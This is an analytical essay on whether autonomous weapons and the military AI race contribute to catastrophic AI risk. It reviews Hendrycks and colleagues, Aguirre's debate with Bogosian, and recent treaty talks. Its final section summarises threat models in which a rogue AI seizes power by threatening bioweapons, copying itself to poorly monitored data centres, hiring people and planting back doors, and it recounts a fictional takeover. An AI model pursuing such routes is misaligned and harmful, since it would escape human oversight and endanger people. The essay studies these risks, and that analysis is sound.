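# Autonomous weapons and the military AI race in arguments about catastrophic AI risk

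## The 2023 paper's argument from autonomous weapons to catastrophe

A lethal autonomous weapons system (LAWS) is a weapon that, once activated, selects and attacks targets without further human action. Militaries want such weapons because they react faster than people, keep working when an enemy jams the operator's radio link, and put fewer soldiers in danger. Much of the public debate about them concerns the laws of war and the morality of letting a machine kill. People who study catastrophic risk from artificial intelligence ask whether these weapons, and the rivalry between states that produces them, could help bring about a disaster on the scale of a nuclear war or worse. In this debate, a catastrophic risk is a risk of devastating harm to very many people, and an existential risk is a risk of extinction or of another disaster from which humanity could not recover, such as a permanent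 worldwide dictatorship.

*An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023), by Hendrycks, Mazeika and Woodside, argues in detail that autonomous weapons could lead to catastrophe. All three worked at the Center for AI Safety (CAIS), a research organisation that Dan Hendrycks founded and directs, and they wrote for a general audience. They sort the dangers into four sources. Malicious use is people deliberately doing harm with AI. An AI race is competition that leads states or companies to deploy unsafe AI or hand it control, though all would be better off if none did. Organizational risks are accidents inside the bodies that build and run AI. Rogue AIs are systems that pursue goals against human interests and that people cannot steer. Autonomous weapons come up mainly under the AI race. If an existential catastrophe happens, they think the most likely reason will be that states and companies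 failed to agree to stop racing. They grant that some of their scenarios are more likely than others but put no probability on any of them, so the argument should be judged as a set of possible routes to disaster.

Hendrycks and colleagues use "loss of control" in two senses. In their military chapter, it mostly means that weapons or command systems act in ways their operators did not intend and cannot stop in time. They quote Richard Danzig, a former US Navy secretary, who expected the American security establishment to "lose control of what it creates" now and then. Danzig was referring to accidents, unforeseen interactions and sabotage. In their chapter on rogue AIs, the phrase means that AI systems pursue goals of their own and people can no longer correct or stop them. A drone swarm that attacks the wrong column because of a software fault is out of control in the first sense, even if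 it has no goals of its own. The difference affects how much harm can result, because a rogue AI would resist efforts to stop it. Hendrycks and colleagues contrast this with an oil spill, which does not resist the people who clean it up.

### From weapons to war

Hendrycks and colleagues call autonomous weapons an "on-ramp" to catastrophe rather than a catastrophe in themselves, because the weapons could lead to one through malicious use, accidents, loss of control or a greater likelihood of war. They expect the weapons to become very effective. In 2020 an AI agent beat an experienced F-16 pilot 5–0 in simulated dogfights. They also cite reports of a drone attack in Libya that year and of an Israeli drone swarm in 2021 as signs that militaries have begun to delegate decisions to AI. Better weapons destroy more in less time, so wars would also become more severe.

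The claim that autonomous weapons make war more likely rests on domestic politics. Public support for a war tends to fall as casualties rise, which gives leaders a reason not to start one. A state that can attack without risking its own soldiers loses that restraint. Remotely piloted drones already have some of this effect, but each needs an operator and a radio link, which limits how many a state can use at once, and autonomous weapons would remove that limit. The reasoning seems strongest for a powerful state that attacks a weak one. It applies less to war between two great powers, since a leader who expects missiles to hit the capital has reasons for restraint besides military casualties.

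Cyberattacks matter to the argument largely because it can be hard to tell who launched them. AI could help attackers find more weaknesses, run many attacks in parallel and cover their tracks. Attacks on physical infrastructure already happen. In 2015 a Russian military unit broke into the Ukrainian power grid and left more than 200,000 people without electricity for several hours. The paper says such attacks are rare because they count as acts of war and invite a military response. If AI makes attackers harder to identify, the threat of retaliation will deter them less, and the victim may retaliate against the wrong country. This step of the argument depends in good part on whether AI will help attackers more than defenders, which the paper leaves open.

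The argument centres on a feedback loop in automated warfare, meaning the use of AI in command, planning and retaliation as well as in single weapons. Modern sensors give commanders more information than people can absorb. AI sorts it and speeds up decisions, so the side that still waits for human judgement falls behind and delegates more to AI, which speeds up combat again. Eventually people can no longer assess the battlefield in time and have to leave decisions to machines. In this account, nobody intends to give up control, and each step is a sensible response to the one before.

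Automatic retaliation makes the loop dangerous. Hendrycks and colleagues point to MonsterMind, a US National Security Agency system that became public through a leak in 2014. The agency was designing it to detect and block cyberattacks on its own, and a later version might have struck back with no person involved. If several states adopt such policies, a false alarm on one side can produce a real attack, which the other side's systems then answer. Hendrycks and colleagues call the result a flash war, a conflict that automated systems start and escalate faster than people can intervene. They take the idea from the Flash Crash of 2010, in which trading algorithms briefly wiped a trillion dollars off share prices, and they add that the market recovered quickly, whereas the damage from a war might be catastrophic. An error can escalate this way only if at least two opponents have automated their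 responses, the systems have permission to use serious force, and the exchange contains no pause in which someone could halt it.

*An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* uses the example of Stanislav Petrov, the Soviet officer on duty on 26 September 1983 when the early-warning system reported several incoming American missiles. Petrov correctly judged the alarm false and ignored it. Had an AI been in charge, the paper argues, the false alarm could have started a nuclear war. Another example in the paper gives less support to human judgement. During the Cuban Missile Crisis, a Soviet submarine under depth charges carried a nuclear torpedo, which could be launched if the captain and the political officer consented. Both did, but Vasili Arkhipov, the flotilla commander, was also on board and persuaded the captain not to launch. Two of the three officers made the wrong decision, and the procedure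 was slow enough for the third to object, which is a reason to value delay as well as human judgement.

The paper also makes two smaller claims about automated warfare. One is that commanders who break the laws of war could blame their machines, which makes prosecution a weaker deterrent. The other is that fast-changing technology makes it hard to tell who would win a war, so a state may start one because it misjudges its chances.

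Military leaders might automate weapons even if they understand the dangers. The paper cites the Cold War, when neither superpower wanted the dangers of the arms race but each kept building weapons for fear of falling behind. President Kennedy reportedly put the odds of nuclear war during the missile crisis at between one in three and even. The paper then describes a hypothetical in which military leaders estimate that giving weapons more autonomy brings a 10 percent chance of losing control over "weaponized superhuman AIs", while refraining brings a 99 percent chance of losing a war. Leaders who see the war as a struggle for existence may accept the 10 percent risk.

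By this point the argument has moved from drones and automated missile batteries to a danger closer to losing control to AI than to losing control over force. A few sentences later, the 10 percent chance of losing control becomes a 10 percent chance of human extinction, as though every such loss would kill everyone. The authors say these outcomes "could" follow, but the 10 percent figure that makes the gamble so alarming applies to a technology well beyond the autonomous weapons the chapter opens with.

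The chapter ends with a short fictional story. Militaries first ask AI systems for advice, find it reliably better than their own, and give the systems more influence. A new technology then makes surprise attacks faster and stealthier. Officials fear that they could not respond in time, so they reluctantly let AI systems control retaliation as well. They had insisted for years on a human in the loop (a rule that a person must approve a decision before the system acts on it), but they let the rule lapse because they do not trust their rivals to follow it. One system then falsely detects an attack and retaliates. The other side's systems respond, and the war ends before anyone works out how it began. Both sides are devastated, but the story does not end in extinction. Lethal autonomous weapons in the ordinary sense play almost no part in it. The disaster comes from automating warning, command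 and retaliation, and it could happen with missiles that exist today.

### The gamble as a two-state game

Hendrycks and colleagues give the two percentages and no model. The game below is an added illustration and does not come from their paper.

Let defeat cost a state's leaders L and extinction cost them E, and suppose that they weight each cost by its probability and add the two. If neither state automates, each has a 50 percent chance of defeat. If only one does, it has a 1 percent chance of defeat and its rival 99 percent, and both face a 10 percent chance of extinction, since extinction spares nobody. If both automate, the chance of defeat returns to 50 percent. The two separate 10 percent risks of extinction combine to 1 − 0.9 × 0.9, or 19 percent. The expected cost to one state is then:

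| | Rival refrains | Rival automates |
|---|---|---|
| State refrains | 0.50 L | 0.99 L + 0.10 E |
| State automates | 0.01 L + 0.10 E | 0.50 L + 0.19 E |

If its rival refrains, a state does better to automate when 0.10 E is less than 0.49 L, or when E is below 4.9 L. If its rival automates, it does better to automate when 0.09 E is less than 0.49 L, or when E is below about 5.4 L. So if extinction is less than 4.9 times as bad as defeat, each state automates whatever the other does. If it is more than about 5.4 times as bad, neither automates. Between those values, each does best to copy the other, so the outcome depends on whether they trust each other to refrain.

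If E = 4 L, two states that both refrain from automating each have an expected loss of 0.50 L. A state that automates alone reduces its own expected loss to 0.41 L and raises its rival's to 1.39 L. The rival therefore automates too, which leaves both at 1.26 L, about two and a half times their expected loss under mutual restraint. With these numbers, the states do fall into the trap that the paper describes.

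The argument holds only for leaders who consider defeat at least roughly a fifth as bad as extinction. A dictator who expects to die with the regime may well think so, but a government that expects to lose a province if defeated probably does not, and would refrain even if its rival went ahead.

The result also depends heavily on the 99 percent. If automating alone moved the chance of defeat only from 50 to 40 percent (and the rival's to 60), states would automate regardless of each other only if extinction were no worse than defeat, which hardly anyone believes. So the argument works only if automation is close to decisive in war. A risk of extinction below 10 percent would strengthen the incentive to automate. With the original 99 percent, leaders who believed the risk to be 1 percent would automate as long as extinction was less than about 49 times as bad as defeat. Leaders who aren't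 reckless about extinction could therefore still race to disaster if they underestimated the risk.

### Armed AI and the paper's remedies

The paper links the arms race to rogue AI in only a few lines, in a late chapter on how the four sources of risk combine. Hendrycks and colleagues write that military competition makes AI weapons more potent and more autonomous, and that if people control those weapons poorly, a loss of control becomes deadlier and "potentially existential". They blame competition and haste more than the weapons themselves for making a loss of control more likely. Elsewhere they mention another route to an existential outcome, in which a small group combines autonomous weapons with surveillance and persuasive AI and locks in its rule over a society, perhaps for good.

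They offer six remedies for the race as a whole: safety regulation, documentation of training data, human oversight of AI decisions, AI for cyberdefence, international coordination, and public control of general-purpose AI. The first two concern companies more than armies. Their main worry about oversight is nuclear command, and they want nuclear-armed states to keep making clear, at home and abroad, that a human must always make the decision to launch. Coordination could range from informal agreements to treaties, and would work best with verification and enforcement. Public control might take the form of a joint international project modelled on CERN, the European particle-physics laboratory. Such a project would leave states with less to compete over.

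The list contains no ban on autonomous weapons. A treaty on the use of AI could in principle include one, but the authors do not propose it. The omission fits the rest of their argument. If the danger lies in rivalry and automated retaliation, banning one class of weapon would leave most of the causes of a flash war in place.

Human oversight has a weakness: the rival militaries in the paper's own story abandon it under pressure. The paper recognises this and asks states to coordinate on keeping their standards. The other remedies depend on this coordination. In terms of the game, a human veto over launches lowers the risk of extinction, but only a verified agreement removes each state's fear of being the only one that held back.

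### *Superintelligence Strategy* and the turn to deterrence

Two years later, Hendrycks wrote about the same rivalry with different co-authors: Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, and Alexandr Wang, then chief executive of the AI company Scale AI. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) advises states on how to get through a competition over superintelligence, defined as AI vastly better than humans at nearly all cognitive tasks. It recommends deterrence between great powers, nonproliferation (keeping advanced chips and dangerous models away from terrorists), and competitiveness.

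The deterrent they describe is the threat of sabotage. A state that builds superintelligence will either control it and be able to dominate everyone else, or fail to control it and endanger everyone, including itself. Rivals have reason to stop the project in both cases, and the authors think they could, because the largest data centres are easy to find and very costly to bury. Rivals could begin with espionage, then covertly interfere with the training of a model, then openly launch cyberattacks on data centres or power plants, and in the extreme case use missiles. A state that expects this will hold back from the most dangerous step, fully automated AI research in which AI systems design their own successors, which the authors call an "intelligence recursion". They call the arrangement Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the mutual assured destruction of the nuclear age. To keep it stable,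 they want states to make their escalation steps known, build data centres far from cities and accept inspections.

In *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) respond to several critics of the scheme. Iskander Rehman, a political scientist at the research institute RAND, and colleagues objected that a state with poor intelligence on its rivals might attack too early and start the conflict it feared. They also doubted that the threat would deter, since a state that gives up its project loses about as much as a state whose project a rival destroys. David Abecassis argued that an intelligence recursion might finish in days or weeks, before anyone could react. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that the danger of escalation comes from the race to superintelligence and would exist without their proposal, that most projections have a recursion taking months to years, and that even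 a determined racer would have to spend heavily on protection. The first reply is fair, since rivals would be tempted to sabotage each other in any case, but it is still unclear whether announcing a doctrine of sabotage would weaken that temptation or strengthen it.

The proposal is also in tension with the 2023 warning that hidden cyberattacks could provoke retaliation, perhaps against the wrong country. In 2025 Hendrycks and colleagues want states to enlarge their arsenal of cyberattacks on AI projects, and they count it as an advantage that some of these attacks leave few traces and cause little diplomatic damage. They repeat the older worry about attribution when discussing terrorism, but they do not reconcile it with their support for attacks that are hard to trace.

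The strategy's threat of sabotage applies to bids for superintelligence, not to weapons, which it recommends building. The executive summary calls the adoption of AI-enabled weapons, along with careful use of AI in command, "increasingly essential" to military strength. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #49*, which summarises the strategy for a lay audience, likewise says AI-enhanced weapons will be crucial to modern defence. Section 6.1 of the strategy sets three near-term tasks: secure a supply of drones that does not depend on Chinese parts, bring AI into command and control, and bring it into offensive hacking. It treats mass production of drones as nearly inevitable for any state that wants to defend itself. Another chapter suggests that superpowers could channel their rivalry into drone manufacturing instead of competing to be the only state with capable AI.

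In 2023, Hendrycks and colleagues treated autonomous weapons as a step toward catastrophe. By 2025, they treated them as fairly conventional weapons and reserved the larger dangers for general-purpose AI. They still expect officials to accept a "double-digit risk" of losing control rather than fall behind a rival, but they now attach that risk to automated AI research instead of the autonomy of weapons. That seems the better place for it, since the 2023 figure already had little to do with drones. They are also less confident in agreements. They dismiss a voluntary moratorium because, they argue, militaries want exactly the capabilities it would forbid, and they reject the CERN-style project, a remedy in 2023, as a variant of a "monopoly" strategy. Their plan still includes treaties and inspections, backed by the threat of sabotage.

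The account of how control is lost has hardly changed. A military without AI would be outmatched, so governments come to depend on automated defences through a series of small, apparently sensible decisions. Section 6.1 cites the 2023 paper for the danger of a flash war and keeps human approval as the safeguard. But it narrows that safeguard, arguing that approval of every minor engagement may matter less than explicit approval of severe or escalatory attacks. It also warns that an overloaded officer may end up clicking "accept, accept, accept".

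Much then depends on whether anyone can tell a minor engagement from an escalatory one in time. In the same section, the authors acknowledge that large numbers of autonomous drones could unintentionally escalate a conflict by approaching a disputed border or misreading an ambiguous signal. Such a clash could begin with actions too minor to require human approval. The authors propose crisis hotlines, routine exchanges between militaries and other confidence-building measures to address this risk.

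## The case for treating autonomous weapons as a catastrophic risk

Hendrycks came to treat autonomous weapons as fairly conventional, but Anthony Aguirre had argued in 2020 that they belong among the catastrophic risks in their own right. Aguirre is a physicist and co-founder of the Future of Life Institute (FLI), a nonprofit that campaigns on dangers from powerful technologies. *Why those who care about catastrophic and existential risk should care about autonomous weapons* (Aguirre, 2020) addressed the effective altruism movement, whose members try to work out where money and effort do the most good. Aguirre believed that parts of the movement doubted the issue mattered much.

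Aguirre gives three reasons for treating autonomous weapons as a catastrophic risk. He argues that some of them are weapons of mass destruction, and that autonomous weapons make war between great powers, and therefore nuclear war, more likely. He also argues that governing them is practice for governing artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can match people at most intellectual work. Kyle Bogosian, who had already written two sceptical posts on the same forum, replied in the comments under Aguirre's post. Both men quantify their claims, so readers can see where they disagree.

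### Which weapons Aguirre would prohibit

Aguirre considers systems that combine AI with physical weapons, and sorts them by what they attack. He excludes cyberweapons and AI that helps people make plans or identify targets.

He would first prohibit small, cheap weapons that hunt people, above all the armed microdrones that FLI portrayed in a 2017 film and called "slaughterbots". He thinks they would be easy to abuse and would give major powers little military advantage. He would generally allow weapons that do not injure anyone and automated defences against missiles and other unmanned objects, which some ships already carry. He is less worried about weapons that attack crewed vehicles and bases, because their targets are more likely to be legitimate military ones, and he would leave negotiators to decide how to treat them. For weapons that stay legal, he suggests agreements on proliferation,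 tracking, attribution and human control.

This proposal fits his first argument better than his second. He would ban weapons that could kill large numbers of civilians. But by his account, the danger of accidental war comes mostly from autonomous weapons that fight each other, and many of those would remain legal. His definition also excludes AI that only advises commanders, although Hendrycks and colleagues' flash war scenario begins with such advice.

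### Mass killing at $400 a death

Aguirre defines a weapon of mass destruction as one that lets a single person kill many people with very little support from others. A swarm of slaughterbots would meet this definition, unlike guns, tanks and aircraft, which require roughly ten times as many people to cause ten times as many deaths.

Each drone is a tiny aircraft with a bullet and some smartphone parts, and Aguirre thinks mass production could bring the price down to $100. If half the drones succeed, each death takes two of them and costs $200. He doubles this to cover delivery, which gives $400 per death and $40 million for 100,000 deaths. A nuclear warhead costs tens to hundreds of millions of dollars, after billions for development. He cites an estimate that a 100-kiloton strike on downtown San Francisco would kill about 200,000 people. On these figures, the drones would kill about as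 cheaply as a warhead and cost far less to develop.

He adds that the drones could plausibly fit in a 40-foot shipping container. The fit would be tight, because killing 100,000 people at a 50 percent success rate would require 200,000 drones, and a container of that length holds about 67 cubic metres, or a third of a litre per drone.

Aguirre also expects people to use such weapons more readily than nuclear ones. The drones could select victims by uniform, language, ethnic group or face, which might make an attacker feel less guilty. They would also leave land and buildings intact for an army that wanted to seize them.

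Bogosian doubts that anyone could kill a city's population this way. He says a $100 microdrone has a range of around 100 metres, and consumer drones that fly 1 to 8 kilometres cost several hundred to several thousand dollars without a weapon or onboard computer. At 20 kilometres an hour, a swarm from a single container would need half an hour to reach people 10 kilometres away. If the drones attacked immediately, people would hear them and warn others by phone. If the drones waited to disperse first, people would notice them overhead. An attacker could use several containers, but would then have to coordinate them, perhaps while the defenders jammed the signals.

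Most people are in a building or a vehicle at any given time, and the rest would need shelter only until the drones' batteries ran out. A city that expected attacks could build covers over its pavements and install launchers for anti-drone munitions or defensive drones. Bogosian also thinks that building hundreds of thousands of autonomous killing machines is too large an industrial project for a terrorist group.

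Aguirre replied that this scenario assumes that methods of attack will improve little and that governments will be willing and able to defend every soft target. Even then, he argued, the defences would be a heavy burden to accept for the sake of allowing the weapons. But he agreed that for attacks with more than a thousand casualties, the greater risk comes from smaller states that build or buy the weapons, though rogue groups might later obtain them from a state.

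Bogosian's objections matter most for two inputs, the price of a drone and the share of drones that succeed. By Aguirre's method, the cost per death is twice the price divided by that share. Suppose, for illustration, that giving each drone a useful range raises its price to $500, and that warning and shelter cut the success rate to 5 percent. Each death then costs $20,000, and killing 100,000 people takes two million drones and $2 billion. A large state could afford that, but the swarm would no longer be a cheap substitute for a nuclear bomb.

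The war in Ukraine has since provided a real price for killing with drones. Founders Pledge, a charity that advises entrepreneurs on their giving, revisited its 2022 report on autonomous weapons in *What happens when war gets automated?* (2026). The charity's research director, Matt Lerner, writes there that Ukrainian drones can kill a Russian soldier for around $1,000. That is only two and a half times Aguirre's figure, and soldiers at the front expect drones and take cover from them, which civilians in a city would not.

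It is less clear whether those drones count as weapons of mass destruction. Lerner calls slaughterbots a regular feature of Ukraine's battlefields, but ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026), an Associated Press report, says that drones able to strike on their own have appeared only in select instances. If most drones still need an operator, killing more people requires more operators. The $1,000 figure therefore supports Aguirre's claim about price, but it does not show whether one person could direct a massacre.

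Forecasts about autonomous weapons have a mixed record. The 2022 report cited a prediction from Metaculus, a site that pools its users' forecasts, about whether an autonomous weapon would carry out an assassination by 2025. The question resolved "no" in January 2025. Lerner considers it a close call, and cites early reports of a Ukrainian drone that locks onto soldiers' faces before it fires. When he wrote, Metaculus users gave a 75 percent chance that slaughterbots would kill more than 50 people outside a military conflict before 2035. Such an attack would be appalling, but the 100,000 deaths in Aguirre's example are 2,000 times that threshold.

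### The effect on the chance of war

In the discussion under his post, Aguirre wrote that the main way autonomous weapons could cause a global catastrophe, at least in the medium term, is probably by escalating a conflict to nuclear war, unless they can replicate themselves. Most of the case therefore depends on his second argument.

Like Hendrycks and colleagues, he expects states to attack more readily when attacking is less risky for them. He adds that the weapons would suit assassins and terrorists, whose attacks can provoke political reactions far larger than the attacks themselves. The weapons could also change the ranking of military powers. The leading states owe their position to decades of spending on equipment and training, and a weapon that improves as quickly as software might cancel much of that advantage.

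Aguirre's greatest worry is accidental war. Commanders, he argues, want to know in advance what a weapon will do, which is already difficult because a battle can present situations unlike any in the weapon's training data. Once autonomous weapons fight each other, an enemy who can predict a weapon can also exploit it. Letting a weapon improvise instead of following simple rules makes it harder for the enemy to defeat, but also harder for its owner to understand. Because both sides would also compete on speed, Aguirre expects something like a flash war, in which the weapons react to one another in ways nobody foresaw. Better AI would not solve the problem, since militaries would use it to make their weapons more adaptable, and a weapon that held back to avoid escalation would be at a disadvantage.

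None of this requires superintelligence, and Simmons-Edler and colleagues, a group of machine-learning researchers, raised a similar concern in 2025 without assuming it. The 2022 report, summarised in Founders Pledge's *Autonomous weapon systems and military artificial intelligence (AI) applications report*, calls autonomous weapons a "threat multiplier" for great-power war, nuclear war and accidents with AGI. It also covers the early-warning and decision-support systems that Aguirre leaves out, and warns of automation bias, people's tendency to trust a machine's output too much.

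Aguirre uses a simple calculation to compare the danger with the benefit of sparing soldiers. Suppose a war fought by human soldiers kills N of them and has a probability p of growing into a nuclear war, which would kill M people. Suppose also that replacing the soldiers with machines raises that probability to q. Expected deaths then change from N + pM to qM, so using machines increases expected deaths whenever (q − p)M is greater than N.

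Aguirre estimates that a large nuclear war would kill 1 to 7 billion people in the first year, and cites estimates of roughly 0.5 to 20 percent for the chance of one between global powers over the next few decades. If autonomous weapons raised that chance by a tenth, it would go from 0.5 to 0.55 percent at the low end, or from 20 to 22 percent at the high end. The additional expected deaths would then range from 500,000 (1 billion × 0.05 percentage points) to 140 million (7 billion × 2 percentage points), which he rounds up to 150 million.

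Bogosian pointed out that the middle of this range is misleading. If a nuclear war would kill 4 billion people and has a 10 percent chance of happening, raising that chance by a tenth, to 11 percent, adds 40 million expected deaths, which is much closer to the bottom of the range than to the top. He compared this with the lives that automation might save. About 87,000 people a year were dying in conflicts involving states, and if automation cut that by a quarter, it would save about 650,000 lives over three decades. He accepted that a one-tenth rise in the chance of nuclear war would still outweigh this saving, but thought that assuming such a rise was too pessimistic. He also conceded that nuclear escalation now seemed to him much more important than some of the direct effects.

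Neither man calculated the break-even point. If a nuclear war would kill 1 billion people, a rise of 0.065 percentage points in its probability would cause 650,000 expected deaths, and if it would kill 7 billion, a rise of about 0.009 points would be enough. The table gives these as relative increases so they can be compared with Aguirre's one-tenth.

| Chance of nuclear war without autonomous weapons | Break-even increase if the war kills 1 billion | Break-even increase if it kills 7 billion |
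|---|---|---|
| 0.5 percent | 13 percent | 1.9 percent |
| 20 percent | 0.33 percent | 0.05 percent |

If automation raised the chance of a major war by a tenth, it would save more lives than it took only in the mildest case, which assumes a small chance of a war that kills 1 billion people. With Bogosian's middle values, raising the chance of war from 10 percent to about 10.016 percent would cancel out the lives saved. Nobody could detect an effect that small in the historical record.

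If autonomous weapons instead made nuclear war less likely by the same tiny amount, they would save 650,000 lives in expectation. Aguirre assumes the one-tenth figure and does not derive it. The dispute therefore depends on whether autonomous weapons make war more or less likely, and by how much. Neither question can be settled by the death toll of a nuclear war.

Bogosian questions whether autonomous weapons would raise or lower the overall risk. A lower threshold for conflict might produce more small clashes without more deaths overall, since an incident that destroys only machines gives leaders less to avenge. He also sees a contradiction in Aguirre's case. If nobody can tell who sent a drone, the victim has a reason to delay retaliation, and if the weapons are so prone to escalation, it is odd that their users would consider them safe. The objection about users seems answerable, because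 a single strike can look safe to the government that orders it and still carry a small risk of escalation, most of which falls on other countries. The claim that leaders have less to avenge when only machines are destroyed is harder to dismiss by argument alone, and needs to be tested against evidence from crises and war games.

### Weapons treaties as practice for governing AGI

Aguirre's third argument could hold even if the weapons were a minor danger. AGI and autonomous weapons both tempt states to race in secret towards systems whose behaviour they cannot fully predict. Any agreement on AGI would have to include militaries, but bodies that work on AI rules, such as the OECD, tend to exclude military questions so that members can agree on the rest. Rival powers therefore get no practice negotiating the issues that would matter most.

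He considered autonomous weapons the easiest place to start. AI researchers overwhelmingly opposed an arms race in them, few companies profited from them yet, and a survey commissioned by campaigners found that 61 percent of the public opposed their use and 22 percent supported it. He also dismissed the worry that advocates would lose influence with the US military by campaigning.

Bogosian expected agreement to be easier on civilian AI, and wondered how much the treaty banning landmines had taught anyone about AGI. Aguirre preferred the Biological Weapons Convention as a comparison. Bogosian wrote that AI weapons might look like a relatively easy area of military coordination for now, but that this would change "in proportion to their battlefield utility". Another commenter observed that states can race even when they know they would all gain from cooperation, as in the two-state game above,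 and Aguirre agreed.

The United Nations talks on autonomous weapons take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, which has 128 member states and decides by consensus, so any one of them can block a deal. António Guterres, the UN secretary-general, wanted negotiations on an agreement to begin by 2026. Formal support was broad. The campaign Stop Killer Robots counted 163 states in support of a General Assembly resolution of October 2026 (*163 states support UNGA resolution on autonomous weapons*). At the conference in Geneva the next month, Brazil, Austria and five other countries proposed to start negotiating rules.

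The conference ended on 21 November 2026 without that commitment. Around 100 countries wanted binding rules soon, according to Geo News' *States agree to UN talks aiming to regulate 'killer robots' by 2028* (2026), but the United States, Russia and Israel opposed them. Delegates agreed to spend two more years working out a possible accord, but did not decide whether it would be binding. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called this a "significant achievement". Max Tegmark, a founder of FLI, complained to the Associated Press that states had only agreed to talk "for the 14th year", ABC News reported.

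Bogosian's prediction has held up better than Aguirre's hope of an easy win. By 2026 drones had proved useful in Ukraine, and major arms producers resisted limits on autonomy. A protocol is still possible by 2028. But if one would set a precedent for AGI, the failure to reach one so far is some evidence that binding rules on AGI will also be hard to get.

In November 2024, Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed "the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons", in the words of the White House's *Readout of President Joe Biden's Meeting with President Xi Jinping* (2024). The official Chinese summary made the same point, the Pakistani newspaper Dawn reported. Biden's national security adviser said the United States and China had never made such a statement before, according to the White House's *On the record press gaggle by APNSA Jake Sullivan* (2024).

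This is closer to what Founders Pledge recommended in 2022, when it advised donors to prioritize confidence-building measures and talks between the key military powers over a binding ban, which it judged less achievable. Founders Pledge later said it had funded US–China dialogues on AI that preceded the statement, and that the commitment entered US law within weeks. It has an interest in crediting those dialogues, and their influence is hard to measure.

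The nuclear statement is useful practice for an agreement on AGI, but it contains no means of verification and probably required little of either government, since leaders have their own reasons to keep launch decisions in their hands. An agreement on AGI would require states to give up something they badly want. The statement also does little to improve the quality of the human decision, because a president with only five minutes to respond to a machine's warning would still be formally in control.

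Two agreements from 2026 are broader. In September, the two governments announced a dialogue on AI and a communication channel for serious incidents, but Berkowitz (2026) noted in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that it was unclear which incidents would qualify. In November, Donald Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen and, according to US Treasury secretary Scott Bessent, agreed that a human should always be involved in military decisions that use AI. A week later, neither side had explained how this would work, as Udinmwen (2026) pointed out in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*.

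In AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), Bessent's wording was looser than the headline. He first referred to "any military decisions" but then said AI should not be autonomous for "major military actions". If only the second phrase applies, minor engagements would not need human approval. *Superintelligence Strategy* leaves the same gap.

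## Whether autonomous weapons matter for losing control to AI

An AI system able to overpower humanity would probably not need autonomous weapons to do it. It could release a pathogen, break into computer networks, steal money or hire people. On LessWrong, an online forum that hosts much of the debate about AI risk, one sceptic answered a campaigner who had called a ban on autonomous weapons the first step towards alignment, the work of making AI systems pursue what people want. The sceptic wrote that such weapons would help in an AI takeover but are "neither necessary nor sufficient" for one, and that a ban would leave alignment unsolved and only soften the consequences of one kind of failure. Someone who wanted to limit what a misaligned AI could do might just as well start with computer security, or with tighter control of laboratories that the AI could pay to make pathogens.

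The 2023 paper by Hendrycks and colleagues gives this objection a good deal of support, even though it warns about military AI. Its chapter on rogue AIs lists ways such a system might gain power. The AI could build a contagious bioweapon and threaten to release it if people moved against it. It could steal cryptocurrency, copy itself to poorly monitored data centres, and hire people to do physical work or guard its hardware. It could play states against one another, offering advanced weapons technology to countries that lag behind and hiding back doors in that technology. It could also hack phones to watch people and pick out opponents to assassinate. A drone would be useful for the assassinations, but nothing on the list requires an AI to capture weapons that an army has already deployed. The capture of deployed weapons comes up only in the chapter on the AI race, in a sentence about hackers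 who hijack AI weapons.

*How Does Artificial Intelligence Pose an Existential Risk?* (Vold and Harris, 2021) treats the control problem, an AI arms race and the weaponization of AI as three separate arguments. The control argument starts from the premise that people could build an AI with a decisive advantage over human intelligence and may be unable to control it. A system's intelligence does not determine its goals, so those goals may conflict with human values. Almost any goal also gives a system reason to pursue certain intermediate aims that could harm people. People could therefore build an AI that threatens humanity's existence. None of these steps mentions weapons, but weapons could still affect whether people can control the system, because an AI that outthinks everyone must have some means of acting on the world, and an automated army would be one.

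Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute are among the most pessimistic writers on the subject. In their 2025 book they argue that people will by default lose control of any superhuman AI they build, according to AI Frontiers' *Summary of "If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies"* (2025). The book includes a fictional takeover, recounted in The Argument's *If someone builds it, will everyone die?*, in which a superintelligent AI releases a very infectious virus that seems mild but causes hundreds of rare cancers, knowing that people will turn to it for cures. The story shows that their argument does not depend on autonomous weapons. A real takeover could still use them, since Yudkowsky and Soares offer the story as one possible path and not as a forecast.

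The campaigner on LessWrong replied that most of the other routes require people's help. Few people are both able and willing to build a pathogen that could end humanity, and mercenaries would have to attack their own communities on a machine's orders. The more help an AI needs, the more likely someone is to notice and stop it. Another participant answered that outrage on social media already draws people into violence. A technician can also fill an order, or a guard can protect a data centre, without learning who is paying or what the work is for. An AI's reliance on people is therefore a weaker safeguard than the campaigner hoped, but it is still a safeguard, and autonomous weapons would remove part of it.

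### Whether a weapons treaty would help

Ben Pace and Oliver Habryka, two members of LessWrong, raised a different worry in the comments when Aguirre published his post there in 2020. They doubted that a treaty on autonomous weapons was worth the effort for people mainly concerned about powerful AI.

Pace thought there was a more than 30 percent chance that the first sufficiently powerful AGI would come from work on science and engineering or on profitable services. He thought a treaty about warfare would be a poor tool for governing that kind of project. Aguirre agreed that AGI might come from the private sector, with governments and armies playing a secondary part, and that his work on weapons would then matter less. Because nobody knew where AGI would come from, he thought it sensible to plan for several possibilities.

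Pace's guess now looks too cautious, if anything. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar report in *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), written for the research organisation Forethought, that by April 2025 only Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI had ever led the results on GPQA Diamond, a difficult benchmark. But an AI that starts as a commercial product can still end up in an army. Davidson and colleagues expect AI from the leading developers to design military systems, and they worry that one company could become the main supplier. A treaty on weapons would not control how such a company trains its models, though it could limit what armies do with them.

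Pace also doubted that a human-in-the-loop rule would achieve much, since the person might approve everything without understanding it. He was unsure whether negotiators could draw a workable line between autonomous weapons and other weapons. Overall, he expected a treaty to improve neither the military use of machine learning nor the development of AGI, and thought it might use up states' and companies' goodwill toward global rules on AI.

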